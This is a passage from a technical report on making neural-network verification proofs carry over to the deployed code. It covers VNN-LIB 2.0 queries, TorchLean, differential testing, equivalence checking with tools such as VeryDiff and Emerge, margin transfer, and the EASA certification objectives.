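The query deliberately omits the opset. The solver must read it from the model file, so the two can't contradict each other. If a query concerns several files with different opsets, the solver should stop with an error, although discussions about relaxing this rule continue. Roy and colleagues also point out that anyone reporting a verification result needs to record both the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions, which people sometimes leave out.

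The exact meaning of a query about a real file isn't fully defined until someone writes a theory for a particular opset. The interface requires a function for each model but doesn't ensure that the function is correct. For example, a theory can satisfy the interface whether or not its convolution reverses the filter. A proof that a solver handles VNN-LIB correctly would therefore be relative to the chosen theory. SONNX's definitions could become such a theory for the operators they cover.

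Roy and colleagues also wrote the complete standard in Agda, a proof assistant that accepts definitions only if they are consistent with one another and cover every case. This is useful because the printed rules can contain errors. The typing rule for networks with the same structure, for example, ends with the keyword for identical networks, apparently by mistake. A human reader will guess the intended word, but a program that followed the printed rule literally would be wrong. The Agda version can serve as the reference and as a starting point for proofs about solvers and other tools. It doesn't prove anything about ONNX or about existing solvers, which have their own code.

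### Typed queries and merged networks

VNN-LIB 1.0 used flat variable names with no shapes or number types. Version 2.0 requires the query to declare both, so a solver can compare the declaration with the ONNX file before it starts.

If a query declares an image of shape [1,3,32,32], with the channels first, and the file expects [1,32,32,3], the type check fails because the shapes don't match. Version 1.0 would have accepted the 3,072 numbers in the wrong order. But type checks can't detect mistakes that leave the shape unchanged, such as swapping the rows and columns of a greyscale image of shape [1,28,28] or exchanging red and blue in a colour image.

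Number types give similar protection. If a team converts a network to 16-bit inputs and outputs, a query that declares float32 no longer fits it, so the team has to notice the change. The language also forbids adding a 16-bit number to a 32-bit one without a conversion. A query can instead use the type `real`, which permits the solver to treat the network as a function on real numbers. The rules then compare only shapes, and the network file may use any number format. Many solvers work with real numbers, so their users will often need `real` and have to go without the number-type check.

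Version 2.0 also allows several networks in one query. Previously, people merged several ONNX models into one file before verification. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not what the product runs and that a solver can't easily reuse results about one copy of a network for another copy.

Monotonicity is a simple case. A team might want to prove that a network's output never falls when its input rises. A counterexample needs two inputs, so the property concerns two runs of the same network. With version 1.0, the team would build an ONNX file that contains the network twice. If it later retrained the network and replaced the weights in only one copy, the verifier would compare two different networks without an error. In version 2.0 the query can be written like this, leaving out the version line:

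```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network f2 (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V float32 [1])
  (declare-output W float32 [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] V[0]))
(assert (> Y[0] W[0]))
```

The phrase `equal-to` requires both declarations to use the same model file, so the team can supply the file it deploys. If the solver finds no X and V that satisfy the assertions, the network is monotonic. The phrase `isomorphic-to` covers two networks with the same graph but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Both phrases let the solver transfer information between the two networks.

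Some merged files will remain because version 2.0 has the same arithmetic as version 1.0. For example, the benchmark designers who added sines and cosines to a power-grid network would still have to put them in the ONNX file.

Queries can now also refer to values inside the network, but only by their tensor names in the ONNX file. PyTorch's exporter generates names such as `val_0`, and a new export may give an old name to a different tensor. If that tensor has the same shape and number type as the old one, the type check will pass and the query will constrain the wrong value. Names don't matter for ordinary queries, because the solver matches inputs and outputs by their order.

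According to Roy and colleagues, several leading solver teams committed to version 2.0 before the 2026 competition. A common command-line interface lets a solver report which features it lacks, so its developers can adopt the language without supporting several networks at once. The project also offers a C++ library that parses and type-checks queries, with versions for Python and Julia, which could replace the solvers' own slightly incompatible parsers. Because tools in the competition could fall back on version 1.0, its results don't show how much of version 2.0 each solver can read.

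### One graph in TorchLean

Networks written in TorchLean don't need a separate copy for the verifier. TorchLean runs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose small kernel checks every proof. An engineer defines layers in a style similar to PyTorch's, and TorchLean turns the program into a graph in which each node has a label such as `linear`, `relu` or `softmax`. The code that runs the network and the code that calculates bounds both use the same definition of each label.

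George and colleagues apply these definitions to real numbers, 32-bit numbers and intervals. An operator's interval rule is sound if the calculated interval contains every output the operator can produce for inputs in the given interval. If every rule is sound, the bounds for the whole graph can be proved sound by going through the nodes in order.

This would prevent one form of the leaky ReLU error. Suppose a developer defines a leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 but copies the interval rule of the plain ReLU. For inputs from −1 to 1, the rule would give outputs from 0 to 1, but the definition returns −0.1 at −1, so the soundness proof would fail.

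A formal definition of an operator doesn't help if the node arrives with the wrong label. TorchLean can import trained weights and captured graphs from PyTorch. For competition problems, a Python script converts the ONNX file and its VNN-LIB query to JSON, which a Lean program reads. If the script labelled a leaky ReLU as a ReLU, the network would still run and the bounds would still hold, but for max(0, x) instead of the leaky ReLU. The script is a parser like those in other verifiers, and Lean doesn't check it. An engineer who imports only the weights has to rewrite the architecture in Lean and may get a setting wrong.

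George and colleagues use three small tests to illustrate errors that TorchLean can expose. In one, a program adds a bias to a table of scores along the wrong axis. If the scores are a 2×2 table of zeros and the bias is (10, 20), both rows of the result should be (10, 20). Using the wrong axis gives the rows (10, 10) and (20, 20) instead, and this result has the same shape as the correct one. TorchLean treats broadcasting as an explicit operation with its own type, so the program has to state which way the bias stretches.

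Another test concerns language models, which must not use later words to predict an earlier one. A wrong mask can leak the later words while the model still produces plausible text. TorchLean includes the mask in its definition of attention, the operation that combines information from different words. The remaining test computes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which can overflow in 32-bit arithmetic as a literal Softmax does. The researchers chose the errors in all three tests in advance, so the tests show that the method can express these distinctions but don't measure how many unknown errors it would find in practice.

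### Numbers and GPU code that Lean does not check

Lean's kernel can't reason about the language's built-in floating-point numbers, so TorchLean includes IEEE32Exec, its own bit-level model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. George and colleagues proved that its core operations return the exact result, rounded, provided that no overflow, infinity or "not a number" occurs. It is a separate assumption that real processors behave like IEEE32Exec.

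TorchLean can call fast GPU routines for matrix products, convolution, attention and other operations, but its proofs don't cover this code either. Each routine is meant to return approximately the same result as the operator's 32-bit definition, under stated conditions on shapes, memory layout, rounding and the order of addition. Where the developers have tested this agreement without proving it, TorchLean records it as an assumption. An assessor would still need a numerical bound on the difference before applying the margin argument.

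Checking has a drawback, which George and colleagues showed on 30 robustness questions about a small digit classifier. They compared bounds calculated in Lean with bounds from α-CROWN, which ran outside Lean and is related to the competition winner's method.

| Method | Where it ran | Questions proved | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.05 |
| CROWN | Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.60 |
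| CROWN with tuned bounds | Lean | 6 of 30 | 14.21 |
| α-CROWN | Outside Lean, CPU | 13 of 30 | 8.39 |
| α-CROWN | Outside Lean, GPU | 13 of 30 | 7.67 |

The seven additional answers can be trusted as TorchLean results only if Lean can replay the bounds behind them. George and colleagues describe the Lean rows as verified, but the program that produced them used fast built-in floating-point numbers, which the kernel treats as a black box. These six proofs therefore depend on an assumption about floating-point arithmetic that a proof with IEEE32Exec could avoid.

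IEEE32Exec is very slow. In an experiment with a neural controller, one search step took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long. Checking a finished result can be much faster. For a linear digit classifier with 64 inputs, the Lean checker took 0.032 milliseconds per image on average and confirmed robustness for 318 of 360 images. A sensible approach is to search with fast tools outside Lean and use Lean only to check what they find, although a linear classifier is about the easiest case to check.

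### Coverage and cost against the benefit

ONNX had 193 operators in 2025, according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), a paper on a tool for specifying and verifying machine-learning components. Sá and colleagues wrote contracts for nine operators, fewer than 5% of that total. This percentage understates how much the contracts cover for verification, because verifiers read only a small part of ONNX. The nine include matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU, which are enough to express the fully connected layers of ACAS Xu.

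The choice of operators is more of a concern than their number. The students leave softmax and batch normalisation to future work, and their list omits average pooling and Resize. A precise definition would be especially useful for these operators, because a different opset, default or setting can change the values while the shapes stay correct. TorchLean covers more kinds of network, including transformers, but George and colleagues name limited coverage as one of its main weaknesses. Each new operator needs a definition and a rule for bounds, and often rules for derivatives and rounding.

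How much a team gains depends on which error it fears.

| Error | SONNX | VNN-LIB 2.0 | TorchLean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export freezes a branch | Not covered | Not covered | No export if the team writes the network in Lean |
| Parser reads a leaky ReLU as a ReLU | Tests against reference code could reveal it | Defines the verdict as wrong but can't detect it | Possible only in an imported network |
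| Query assumes 32 bits, file uses 16 | Not covered | Type error, unless the query uses `real` | The engineer chooses the number format explicitly |
| GPU routine rounds differently | Not covered | Not covered | Recorded as an assumption |

VNN-LIB 2.0 requires the least work to adopt, since a team only has to write its queries in the new format and use a solver that reads them. TorchLean provides the strongest connection between running a network and proving properties of it, but only if the team is willing to define the network in Lean. Most teams that already have a trained PyTorch model will import it instead, which reintroduces an unchecked translation.

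SONNX's reference code could be useful before its complete profile is. Critical Software suggests using the verified implementation as an oracle, a trusted source of correct outputs for testing faster implementations. A team could also use this code to test a verifier's parser one operator at a time, without changing its exporter or verifier.

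## Testing and proving that two versions of a network agree

Even without a formal definition of ONNX, a team can use differential testing, which means running two versions of a network on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. This can find many translation errors, but it covers only the inputs the team tried. To extend a proof about the verifier's version h to the deployed code d, the team needs a bound on the difference between their outputs throughout the verified region, or a proof that both always choose the same class there.

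### Which versions to compare

| Pair | Step that the comparison tests | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| f and g | Export | The trained model in evaluation mode, and ONNX Runtime with graph rewrites off |
| g and h | Parsing | ONNX Runtime and the verifier |
| g and d | Code generation, compilation or quantisation | ONNX Runtime and the product's code on its own processor |
| h and d | Everything between the proof and the product | The verifier and the product's code |

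The comparison of h with d is the most directly relevant to the proof. The other comparisons help to locate a fault, and comparing f with g can reveal a fault that the rest do not. For example, if the exporter froze a branch, g, h and d may agree perfectly with one another but differ from the trained model f.

The deployed code may run only on a test board, which makes it awkward to compare directly with the verifier. The team can instead compare each with g. If, on a given input, g and h differ by at most 0.01 and g and d differ by at most 0.02, then h and d differ by at most 0.03 on that input. A file that went through a simplifier counts as two versions, one before and one after, as in the tests of the ONNX Optimizer.

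### How to get an output from a verifier

A verifier returns only a verdict, so the team can't read the output of h directly. Instead, they shrink the input region to a single point and check whether the verifier can prove that the output there is close to the value from ONNX Runtime.

For the leaky ReLU with slope 0.1, ONNX Runtime returns −0.1 at x = −1. The query fixes the input at −1 and defines a counterexample as any output below −0.101 or above −0.099. If the parser read the file correctly, the verdict is "holds". If it built a plain ReLU instead, h returns 0 and the verdict is "violated". A parser that used the default slope of 0.01 would also fail, because h would return −0.01.

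Some tools print the bounds they calculated, so there is no need to guess a tolerance. When the input is a single point, the lower and upper bounds should nearly coincide, because each ReLU receives a known value and the verifier has nothing to over-approximate. The output values reported with a counterexample are less reliable for this purpose, because the tool may have computed them by running the original file instead of its internal representation.

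A point query tests the parser but hardly tests the rest of the verifier, because the verifier never has to bound a ReLU whose input could have either sign. Checking the verifier's bounds on a wide region against outputs from ONNX Runtime, as described earlier, is a better test of the rest.

### Choosing the inputs

Testing on samples from the dataset shows how the versions compare on the inputs the team expects in service, but it may miss a translation error. If every image has a black border, average pooling may give the same result at the edge whether or not it counts the padding, because the edge pixels are 0. Testing on an image whose pixels are all equal can't detect that a parser swapped rows and columns. Images with random pixels avoid both problems.

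For a property about a region, the team should also test the region's centre and corners, and inputs at which an operator changes its behaviour, such as 0 for a ReLU or a tie for ArgMax. Uniform random sampling rarely lands near a particular corner. For example, the probability that 20 given input variables all fall in the top tenth of their ranges is 10⁻²⁰.

The team can also search for inputs on which the two versions disagree. A simple search starts from a random input, changes it slightly, and keeps the change if the two outputs move further apart. If both versions run in PyTorch, the team can use gradients to choose which change to try. In the compiler experiments by Chen and colleagues, labels changed only on inputs found by a deliberate search.

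Testing each operator separately isn't enough. In their export study, Jajal and colleagues reduced the operator sequences linked to wrong outputs to their shared parts, which were three to five operators long. They suggest measuring how many operator sequences a converter's tests cover. A team with an unusual custom layer could export that layer and its neighbours as a small network and test it on far more inputs than would be practical with the full network.

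### Comparing values inside the network

Two versions of a network can produce the same final output even when their intermediate values differ. For example, if a faulty layer returns −5 instead of −3 and a ReLU follows, both versions continue with 0, and the error shows up only on other inputs. Comparing intermediate tensors can expose the error sooner and shows where the versions first diverge.

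The difficulty is finding tensors that correspond in the two versions. After a simplifier folds batch normalisation into a convolution, the convolution's original output no longer exists, so the earliest value to compare is the normalised result. One version may also store a tensor transposed. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presents Emerge, which pairs tensors by running both versions and comparing the values. If two tensors don't match directly, Emerge tries transposing, reshaping, splitting or joining them to make them match.

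Zhan and colleagues tested Emerge on 13 known bugs in Transformers and vLLM, two libraries that run the same language models with different code. Emerge detected 10 and identified the faulty operator in 6 cases. TTrace, which compares recorded intermediate values with those of a trusted reference, detected 7 and never identified the exact operator.

Small differences also accumulate from layer to layer, so a late layer can look faulty when the error came from earlier layers. To avoid this, the team can feed the reference version's intermediate values into each layer of the other version and compare the outputs one layer at a time.

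### Setting a tolerance

A common test accepts two outputs u and v if

|u − v| ≤ a + r|v|,

where a is an absolute tolerance and r a relative one. With a = 10⁻⁶ and r = 10⁻⁵, an output of 100 may differ by about 0.001, but an output of 0 may differ by only 10⁻⁶. A relative tolerance alone would demand an exact match at 0.

No tolerance is standard, and fixed values such as the 10⁻⁷ that Jajal and colleagues used do not depend on the network or the property. Checking for a translation fault and checking whether the difference is small enough for the proof require different tolerances, so it helps to separate them.

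To tell faults from ordinary rounding differences, the team can estimate the size of the rounding differences by running the same ONNX file in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. If the results differ by about 10⁻⁶, a difference of 10⁻³ between g and h needs an explanation, even if it is small enough for the proof to hold, because the same fault could have a much larger effect on another input, as with a wrong ε in batch normalisation. For quantised code, the reference should be a quantised ONNX file, because the differences caused by quantisation would otherwise hide small faults.

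Whether the proof carries over depends on the property's margin, which may be thousands of times larger than the rounding differences.

### What 10,000 matching outputs show

Suppose the two versions differ by more than the tolerance with probability p on an input drawn from some distribution. The probability that n independent inputs all match is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest mismatch probability that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

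p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large n.

| Independent inputs, all matching | Upper bound on the mismatch probability, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.000001 |

The published example for SlimONNX used ten random inputs, so by itself it couldn't rule out mismatches on a quarter of such inputs. A network that runs 50 times a second processes 180,000 inputs an hour, so even a mismatch probability of 0.0003 would mean about 54 mismatches an hour.

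The calculation assumes independent inputs. Ten thousand frames from one flight provide much less evidence than ten thousand independent images, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The bound also applies only to the distribution the team sampled. If the test images were all taken in daylight, the bound doesn't cover night flights. If the team fixes a bug the test revealed, it should draw new inputs for the next test, because the fix may work better on the old inputs than on new ones.

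The bound gives no information about the worst input in a region. For example, two networks with one input between 0 and 1 might agree except on an interval of width 0.0001, where one of them has a spike. Three ReLUs are enough to build such a spike. A test with 10,000 uniform random inputs has a 37% chance of missing the interval. A spike a thousand times narrower could be just as high, and the test would almost certainly miss it. A property that must hold for every input could still fail there.

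### Carrying a margin over to the deployed code

The margin argument needs a factor of 2 when the property compares two scores. Suppose the verifier has proved that the score of the correct class c leads every other score by at least m throughout a region. Suppose also that no output of d differs from the corresponding output of h by more than ε there. (This ε has nothing to do with the constant in batch normalisation.) For any other class j, the worst case is that d lowers the correct score by ε and raises the other by ε:

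d_c(x) ≥ h_c(x) − ε and d_j(x) ≤ h_j(x) + ε.

Subtracting gives

d_c(x) − d_j(x) ≥ h_c(x) − h_j(x) − 2ε ≥ m − 2ε.

With m = 0.10 and ε = 0.03, the lead in d is at least 0.04, so the deployed code chooses the correct class everywhere in the region. The lead can be exactly 0.04, since d may return 0.57 and 0.53 when h returns 0.60 and 0.50. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a rule of this form in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* to transfer robustness results between a network and its pruned version, which has had less useful parts removed. If a property compares one output with a fixed limit, the margin shrinks by at most ε, because only one score can move.

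An ordinary robustness proof shows only that the lead is positive, so the team needs a stronger query that adds the margin to the usual condition for a counterexample. If Y[0] is the correct score and Y[1] a wrong one, the condition becomes `(<= Y[0] (+ Y[1] 0.10))`, with one such alternative for each wrong class. If the verifier's parser doesn't accept sums, the team can subtract 0.10 from the correct class's bias in the last layer and use the ordinary query. It then has to keep the modified file separate from the one it ships.

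It makes sense to determine ε first. With ε = 0.03, a proved lead of just over 0.06 is enough, and requiring 0.10 could replace a provable property with a false one. For some images the network won't have the required margin, and the team can then try a smaller region or a more precise implementation.

The factor of 2 is sometimes pessimistic. If d adds 0.03 to every score, all the leads stay the same, but the rule still subtracts 0.06. A team that can bound the change in the lead itself can subtract that bound instead of 2ε.

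### Why a measured difference is not enough

The largest difference found in testing, as in the tests behind the error budgets of Valot and colleagues, is only a lower bound on the largest difference in the region. Suppose the maximum over 10,000 samples is 0.03, but the true maximum is 0.06 at an input nobody tried. Then m − 2ε is 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02, and the deployed code could choose the wrong class at that input.

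The sample supports a weaker claim. If all 10,000 inputs were drawn independently from the region and none differed by more than 0.03, the team can be 95% confident that d gives the correct class on at least 99.97% of inputs drawn in the same way. This may be good enough for some uses, but the team should tell the assessor that the claim is statistical. *SimCert* (2026) proposes similar probabilistic certificates for compressed networks.

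A proved ε usually has two parts. The first bounds the difference between two mathematical functions, such as the original and the quantised network. The second bounds the rounding error in the deployed code, given its processor, number format and order of operations. If the parts are 0.02 and 0.01, ε is 0.03. A tool that treats both networks as functions on the real numbers can prove only the first part, 0.02.

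### Two definitions of equivalence

Tools that compare whole networks use two main definitions of equivalence. Two networks are ε-equivalent on a region if their outputs differ by less than ε for every input in it. This is the bound that margin transfer needs, if the difference is measured as the largest difference in any single output. Two classifiers are same-class equivalent, or Top-1 equivalent, on a region if they give every input in it the same top-ranked class. If h is robust on a region and same-class equivalent to d there, d is also robust there, and no margin is needed.

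Neither definition implies the other. The scores (0.501, 0.499) and (0.499, 0.501) differ by only 0.002 but give different classes. The scores (10, 0) and (1, 0) give the same class but differ by 9.

Checking ε-equivalence and checking same-class equivalence are both about as hard as ordinary verification. Deciding ε-equivalence for ReLU networks was already known to be coNP-complete, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proved the same for same-class equivalence.

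### Joining two networks into one

An ordinary verifier can check equivalence if the team joins the two networks into one. The joint network feeds the same input to both and subtracts one output from the other, and the property is that the difference stays between −ε and ε. Before VNN-LIB 2.0, this required a merged ONNX file. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a related tool, MILPEquiv, which writes both networks and the property as one optimisation problem. The two networks may have different structures.

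With a joint encoding, a verifier may overestimate how much the two networks can differ because it doesn't fully account for their similarity. Suppose one network computes 2x and the other 2.01x, with x between −1 and 1. The true difference is at most 0.01. Simple interval arithmetic gives the ranges [−2, 2] and [−2.01, 2.01], so it allows a difference of up to 4.01. Verifiers that track linear relationships avoid this problem in linear layers, but at a ReLU whose input can have either sign, they over-approximate each network separately and treat the two errors as unrelated.

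### Bounding the difference layer by layer

Differential verification calculates bounds on the difference directly. It goes through both networks at the same time and keeps a bound on how far apart they are after each layer. If the layers multiply their inputs x₁ and x₂ by the weights w₁ and w₂, then

w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ = w₁(x₁ − x₂) + (w₁ − w₂)x₂.

The first term carries forward the difference that already existed, and the second adds the difference between the weights. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so it can't increase the bound.

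In the example, the two networks differ by at most 0.01 after the first layer. Suppose a ReLU follows, then a layer with weight 3 in the first network and 3.02 in the second. After the ReLU, the second network's value lies between 0 and 2.01. The final difference is therefore at most 3 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 2.01 = 0.0702, which occurs at x = 1. Bounding each network's output separately would allow a difference of up to 6.07.

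Teuber and colleagues built this method into a tool called VeryDiff. It propagates three sets at once, one for each network and one for their difference, and records how the values in each set depend on the input. If the bound is too large, it splits the input region and repeats the analysis on the parts. The tool assumes both networks have the same number of layers, but the layers can differ in width because the narrower one can be padded with zeros.

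The team compared VeryDiff with other tools on aircraft collision avoidance networks and digit classifiers. In each pair, one network was a pruned version of the other, and some of the pruned networks had been trained further.

| Tool | Method | ε-equivalence proofs, collision avoidance | ε-equivalence proofs, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | Bounds on the difference | 150 | 352 |
| α,β-CROWN | General verifier | 121 | 175 |
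| Marabou | General verifier | 110 | 10 |
| NNEquiv | Equivalence checker that ignores weight differences | 37 | 0 |
| MILPEquiv | Joint optimisation problem | 16 | No result |

On the digit classifiers, α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples and VeryDiff found 62, probably because α,β-CROWN has better methods for attacking a network. It is sensible to use a general verifier first to search for a disagreement between the two versions, then try to prove equivalence with a specialised tool if the search finds nothing.

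### Same-class equivalence needs a margin too

Bounds on the difference didn't help VeryDiff prove same-class equivalence, and even slowed it down. This is because same-class equivalence has to hold even where the first network's top two scores are almost tied, and there a difference, however small, can reverse their order.

Teuber and colleagues therefore require both networks to choose the same class only where the first network's Softmax confidence is at least a threshold δ. At that confidence, its top score leads every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. If no score differs by more than 1.09 between the networks, the same score still leads in the second network, so the class can't change.

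They tested this on classifiers of particle jets from CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where pruning helps meet strict time limits. VeryDiff proved 77 of these properties, and α,β-CROWN proved 18. But some of the guarantees are very weak. For three networks, both tools succeeded only for inputs with a confidence of at least 0.9999999.

### How large the networks can be

The experiments with VeryDiff used small benchmarks. The original ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each, and the results don't show whether VeryDiff would work for a large object detector. Teuber and colleagues warn that the method's advantage may shrink as the weights differ more or as approximation errors build up over many ReLUs.

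Two translations of one network should be easier to compare than a network and its pruned version, because their weights are nearly identical. But a simplifier that merges layers can leave one translation with fewer layers than the other, so the layers no longer match one to one. For quantised networks, Teuber and colleagues point to QEBVerif, a specialised tool.

*SimCert* states that existing differential tools don't support pruned networks, but VeryDiff was evaluated largely on pruned networks. The statement may be true of older tools that require the two networks to have identical architectures.

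Emerge handles much larger models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but it tries to match two graphs piece by piece and doesn't calculate how far their outputs can differ.

### When one parser reads both files

An equivalence checker also has to read both networks, usually with the same parser. Suppose the original file contains a leaky ReLU with slope 0.1, and a faulty simplifier replaces it with a plain ReLU. If the checker's parser also reads every leaky ReLU as a ReLU, the checker builds the same function twice and proves a difference of 0, even though the real difference at x = −1 is 0.1.

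Such a proof shows only that the parser's two readings of the files agree. It can reveal a changed weight, because the parser would read different numbers, but not a change that the parser ignores.

Emerge has a similar limitation. It captures both versions with the same PyTorch component. It missed three of the 13 known bugs. Two were in branches that the test inputs didn't trigger, and one was in weight loading, which happens outside the captured graph.

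Running point queries on each file and comparing the results with ONNX Runtime's output tests the parser separately and takes little effort. Repeating the equivalence check with a tool that has an independent parser also helps. If the product itself runs ONNX Runtime, with the same version and settings, then ONNX Runtime's interpretation of the file is the correct reference. If the product runs generated C code, the checker should start from a description of that code. Otherwise it compares two ONNX files, neither of which is the code the product runs.

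### Checking each conversion or proving the converter

Translation validation checks each conversion afterward by comparing the original network with the converted one. The alternative is to prove once that the converter preserves the function of every network it accepts.

Emerge shows how such a check could work, although it compares two independently written implementations instead of a converter's input and output. It first matches the weights of the two graphs, including transposed copies. If two operators are the same and have matching inputs, their outputs must match too. Where the graphs use different operators but produce similar values, Emerge proposes a general rule that would explain the match, checks the rule, and applies it wherever it fits. The check succeeds when the final outputs match.

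One of Emerge's rules replaces splitting a tensor into pieces of 512 with splitting it into three equal pieces, or the reverse. The two give the same result if the tensor's width is 1,536, but at a width of 1,600, splitting into pieces of 512 leaves a fourth piece of 64. Emerge therefore adds a condition on the width, and an automatic solver proves the rule under that condition.

For more complex operators, including linear layers, Softmax and fused attention routines, Emerge only tests the rules on random inputs. Zhan and colleagues label such rules "empirically validated", yet they describe the overall result as full functional equivalence. That claim is too strong, because if even one rule in the chain was tested rather than proved, the conclusion depends on sampling. Emerge also accepts differences of up to 10⁻² by default when it looks for matching values, so its result can't supply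 the ε for margin transfer.

The method looks practical for finding faults. A check took between 11 and 350 seconds, depending on the model. Emerge found eight previously unknown problems, which developers confirmed. In GPT-2, for example, some faster attention routines silently ignored a setting that scales the attention scores. The default routine applied it, so a test of the default configuration would not have found the bug.

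| | Translation validation | Proof of the converter |
|---|---|---|
| Work for each network | A new check after every conversion | None, if the network meets the proof's conditions |
| Work after a converter update | None, unless the output uses new operators | The developers have to repair the proof |
| Definitions required | Only the operators in this network | Every operator that the converter supports |
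| What can go wrong | The check may fail to confirm a correct conversion | The definitions may not match what the tools really do |

Proving a converter correct requires an exact definition of what its input and output formats mean, and ONNX doesn't yet have one. The SONNX group's proofs for single operators help, but they don't cover PyTorch's exporter or a verifier's parser. PyTorch's exporter changes often, and each change could invalidate part of a proof. A project that ships one network has only a few conversions to check, so translation validation, which checks each conversion separately, is likely to be much less work than proving the converter correct.

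## The evidence an assessor needs

An assessor rarely repeats a team's comparisons and proofs, so has to judge from the team's records whether P(d) follows. Draft aviation guidance describes much of what those records should cover, but its implementation objectives don't mention the verifier's own copy of the network.

### The status of the guidance

Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) lists objectives for companies seeking approval for products containing machine learning. EASA describes the objectives as usable but not definitive. It can still apply them to a single project, and *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA has done so for the first applications from several manufacturers.

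A proposed Issue 03 adds further AI techniques and more autonomous systems. Comments closed on 12 August 2026, and EASA (2026) still listed the issue as proposed in a September conference paper. The agency published its first proposal for formal specifications, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

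The industry standard is a joint draft by two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe (as ED-324) and SAE International in the United States (as ARP6983). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, gives June 2026 as the publication target and mentions about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft and shows that the target has since moved to 31 December 2026.

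The draft covers only networks that learn offline from labelled examples and don't change in service. It goes no higher than design assurance level C, on a scale from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions whose failure has no effect on safety. EASA also excludes levels A and B for now, so neither document yet offers a route to approval for the functions where a proof would be most valuable.

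The American regulator, the FAA, works case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a level D function, meaning that an error would have limited consequences.

For road vehicles, SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800:2024 as focused on safety over the whole life cycle of AI development and deployment. Conversion is part of that life cycle, but that alone doesn't require anyone to compare the network before and after conversion. A team that cites ISO/PAS 8800, or the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural network robustness, to support its conversion should therefore name the clause it relies on.

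### Two Vs with a description between them

Engineers often draw the development of a safety-related system as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to detailed design, and the right side runs up through the tests. A joint project of EASA and the company Daedalean adapted this to machine learning by putting two Vs side by side to form a W. In the first V, the team prepares data, trains the network and verifies the trained model. In the second, it implements the model for the product and verifies the implementation.

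The MLMD, the description of the trained model, belongs at the middle peak of the W. Valot and colleagues describe it as a permanent record that has a defined meaning and omits training details such as the learning rate. They derive two objectives from the draft guidance, in their own wording. The first is that the description must unambiguously define every operator and the rules for combining operators. The second is that the implementation must preserve the meaning of the description, so that the team doesn't have to repeat all the earlier verification on the product.

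An ONNX file alone doesn't quite meet the first objective, because some operator definitions have gaps. Until SONNX publishes its stricter profile, a team can add a supplement that defines, for example, what happens when an integer overflows. Another exchange format, NNEF, is also a candidate. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* proposes extending it so that engineers can trace how they distributed a network's calculations over parallel hardware.

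EASA's concept paper has a similar sequence of objectives. These are the ones that bear most directly on translation:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| LM-15 | Capture a description of the final trained model |
| IMP-01 | Set requirements for conversion, including tolerances for comparing outputs |
| IMP-02 | Validate the model description and these requirements |
| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion and optimisation after training, with its tools and hardware, and validate its effect |
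| IMP-06 | Verify that no transformation has adversely altered the defined model properties |
| IMP-07 | Assess differences between the training platform and the one used to verify the implemented model |
| IMP-08 | Evaluate the implemented model on the test data |
| CM-01 | Keep versions, changes and archives under control |

LM-15 is a single sentence and doesn't specify how precise the description has to be. For IMP-04, EASA expects the applicant to confirm that "no impact on the model behaviour is foreseen". That wording does little to rule out mistakes such as exporting a frozen branch, because an applicant who makes one doesn't foresee it.

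IMP-06 is the most useful objective for formal verification. Under IMP-06, the applicant lists in advance the properties that the implementation must preserve, and EASA expects checking them to require specific techniques such as formal methods. If the applicant lists property P, it must show that P still holds after the conversion.

Without P in the list, the team could meet its accuracy requirements even if the proof no longer held after conversion. If one of 2,000 test outputs moves by 1 after conversion, the mean absolute error rises by at most 0.0005. That could easily stay within the limit, but the changed output may violate a property that the verifier had proved.

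EASA's concept paper lists Winograd convolution among the optimisations that may be allowable during implementation, provided the model's behaviour stays within the expected tolerances. But Jia and Rinard found that Winograd's rounding can invalidate a robustness proof with a tiny margin. A tolerance suitable for accuracy can therefore be too loose for a robustness proof, so the team should derive a separate one from the proved margin.

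The implementation objectives cover the network's path from the trained model f, through g, to the product d. The verifier's copy h branches off this path, so an applicant could identify every conversion along it without mentioning the parser, even though the proof depends on the parser.

EASA (2026) suggests that an AI-based tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is reliable enough for its purpose, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A verifier isn't normally an AI-based tool, but the same approach is sensible for it. Nobody can check a "holds" verdict by replaying an input, so the team needs separate evidence about the parser and the verifier's reasoning.

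### What a hash can establish

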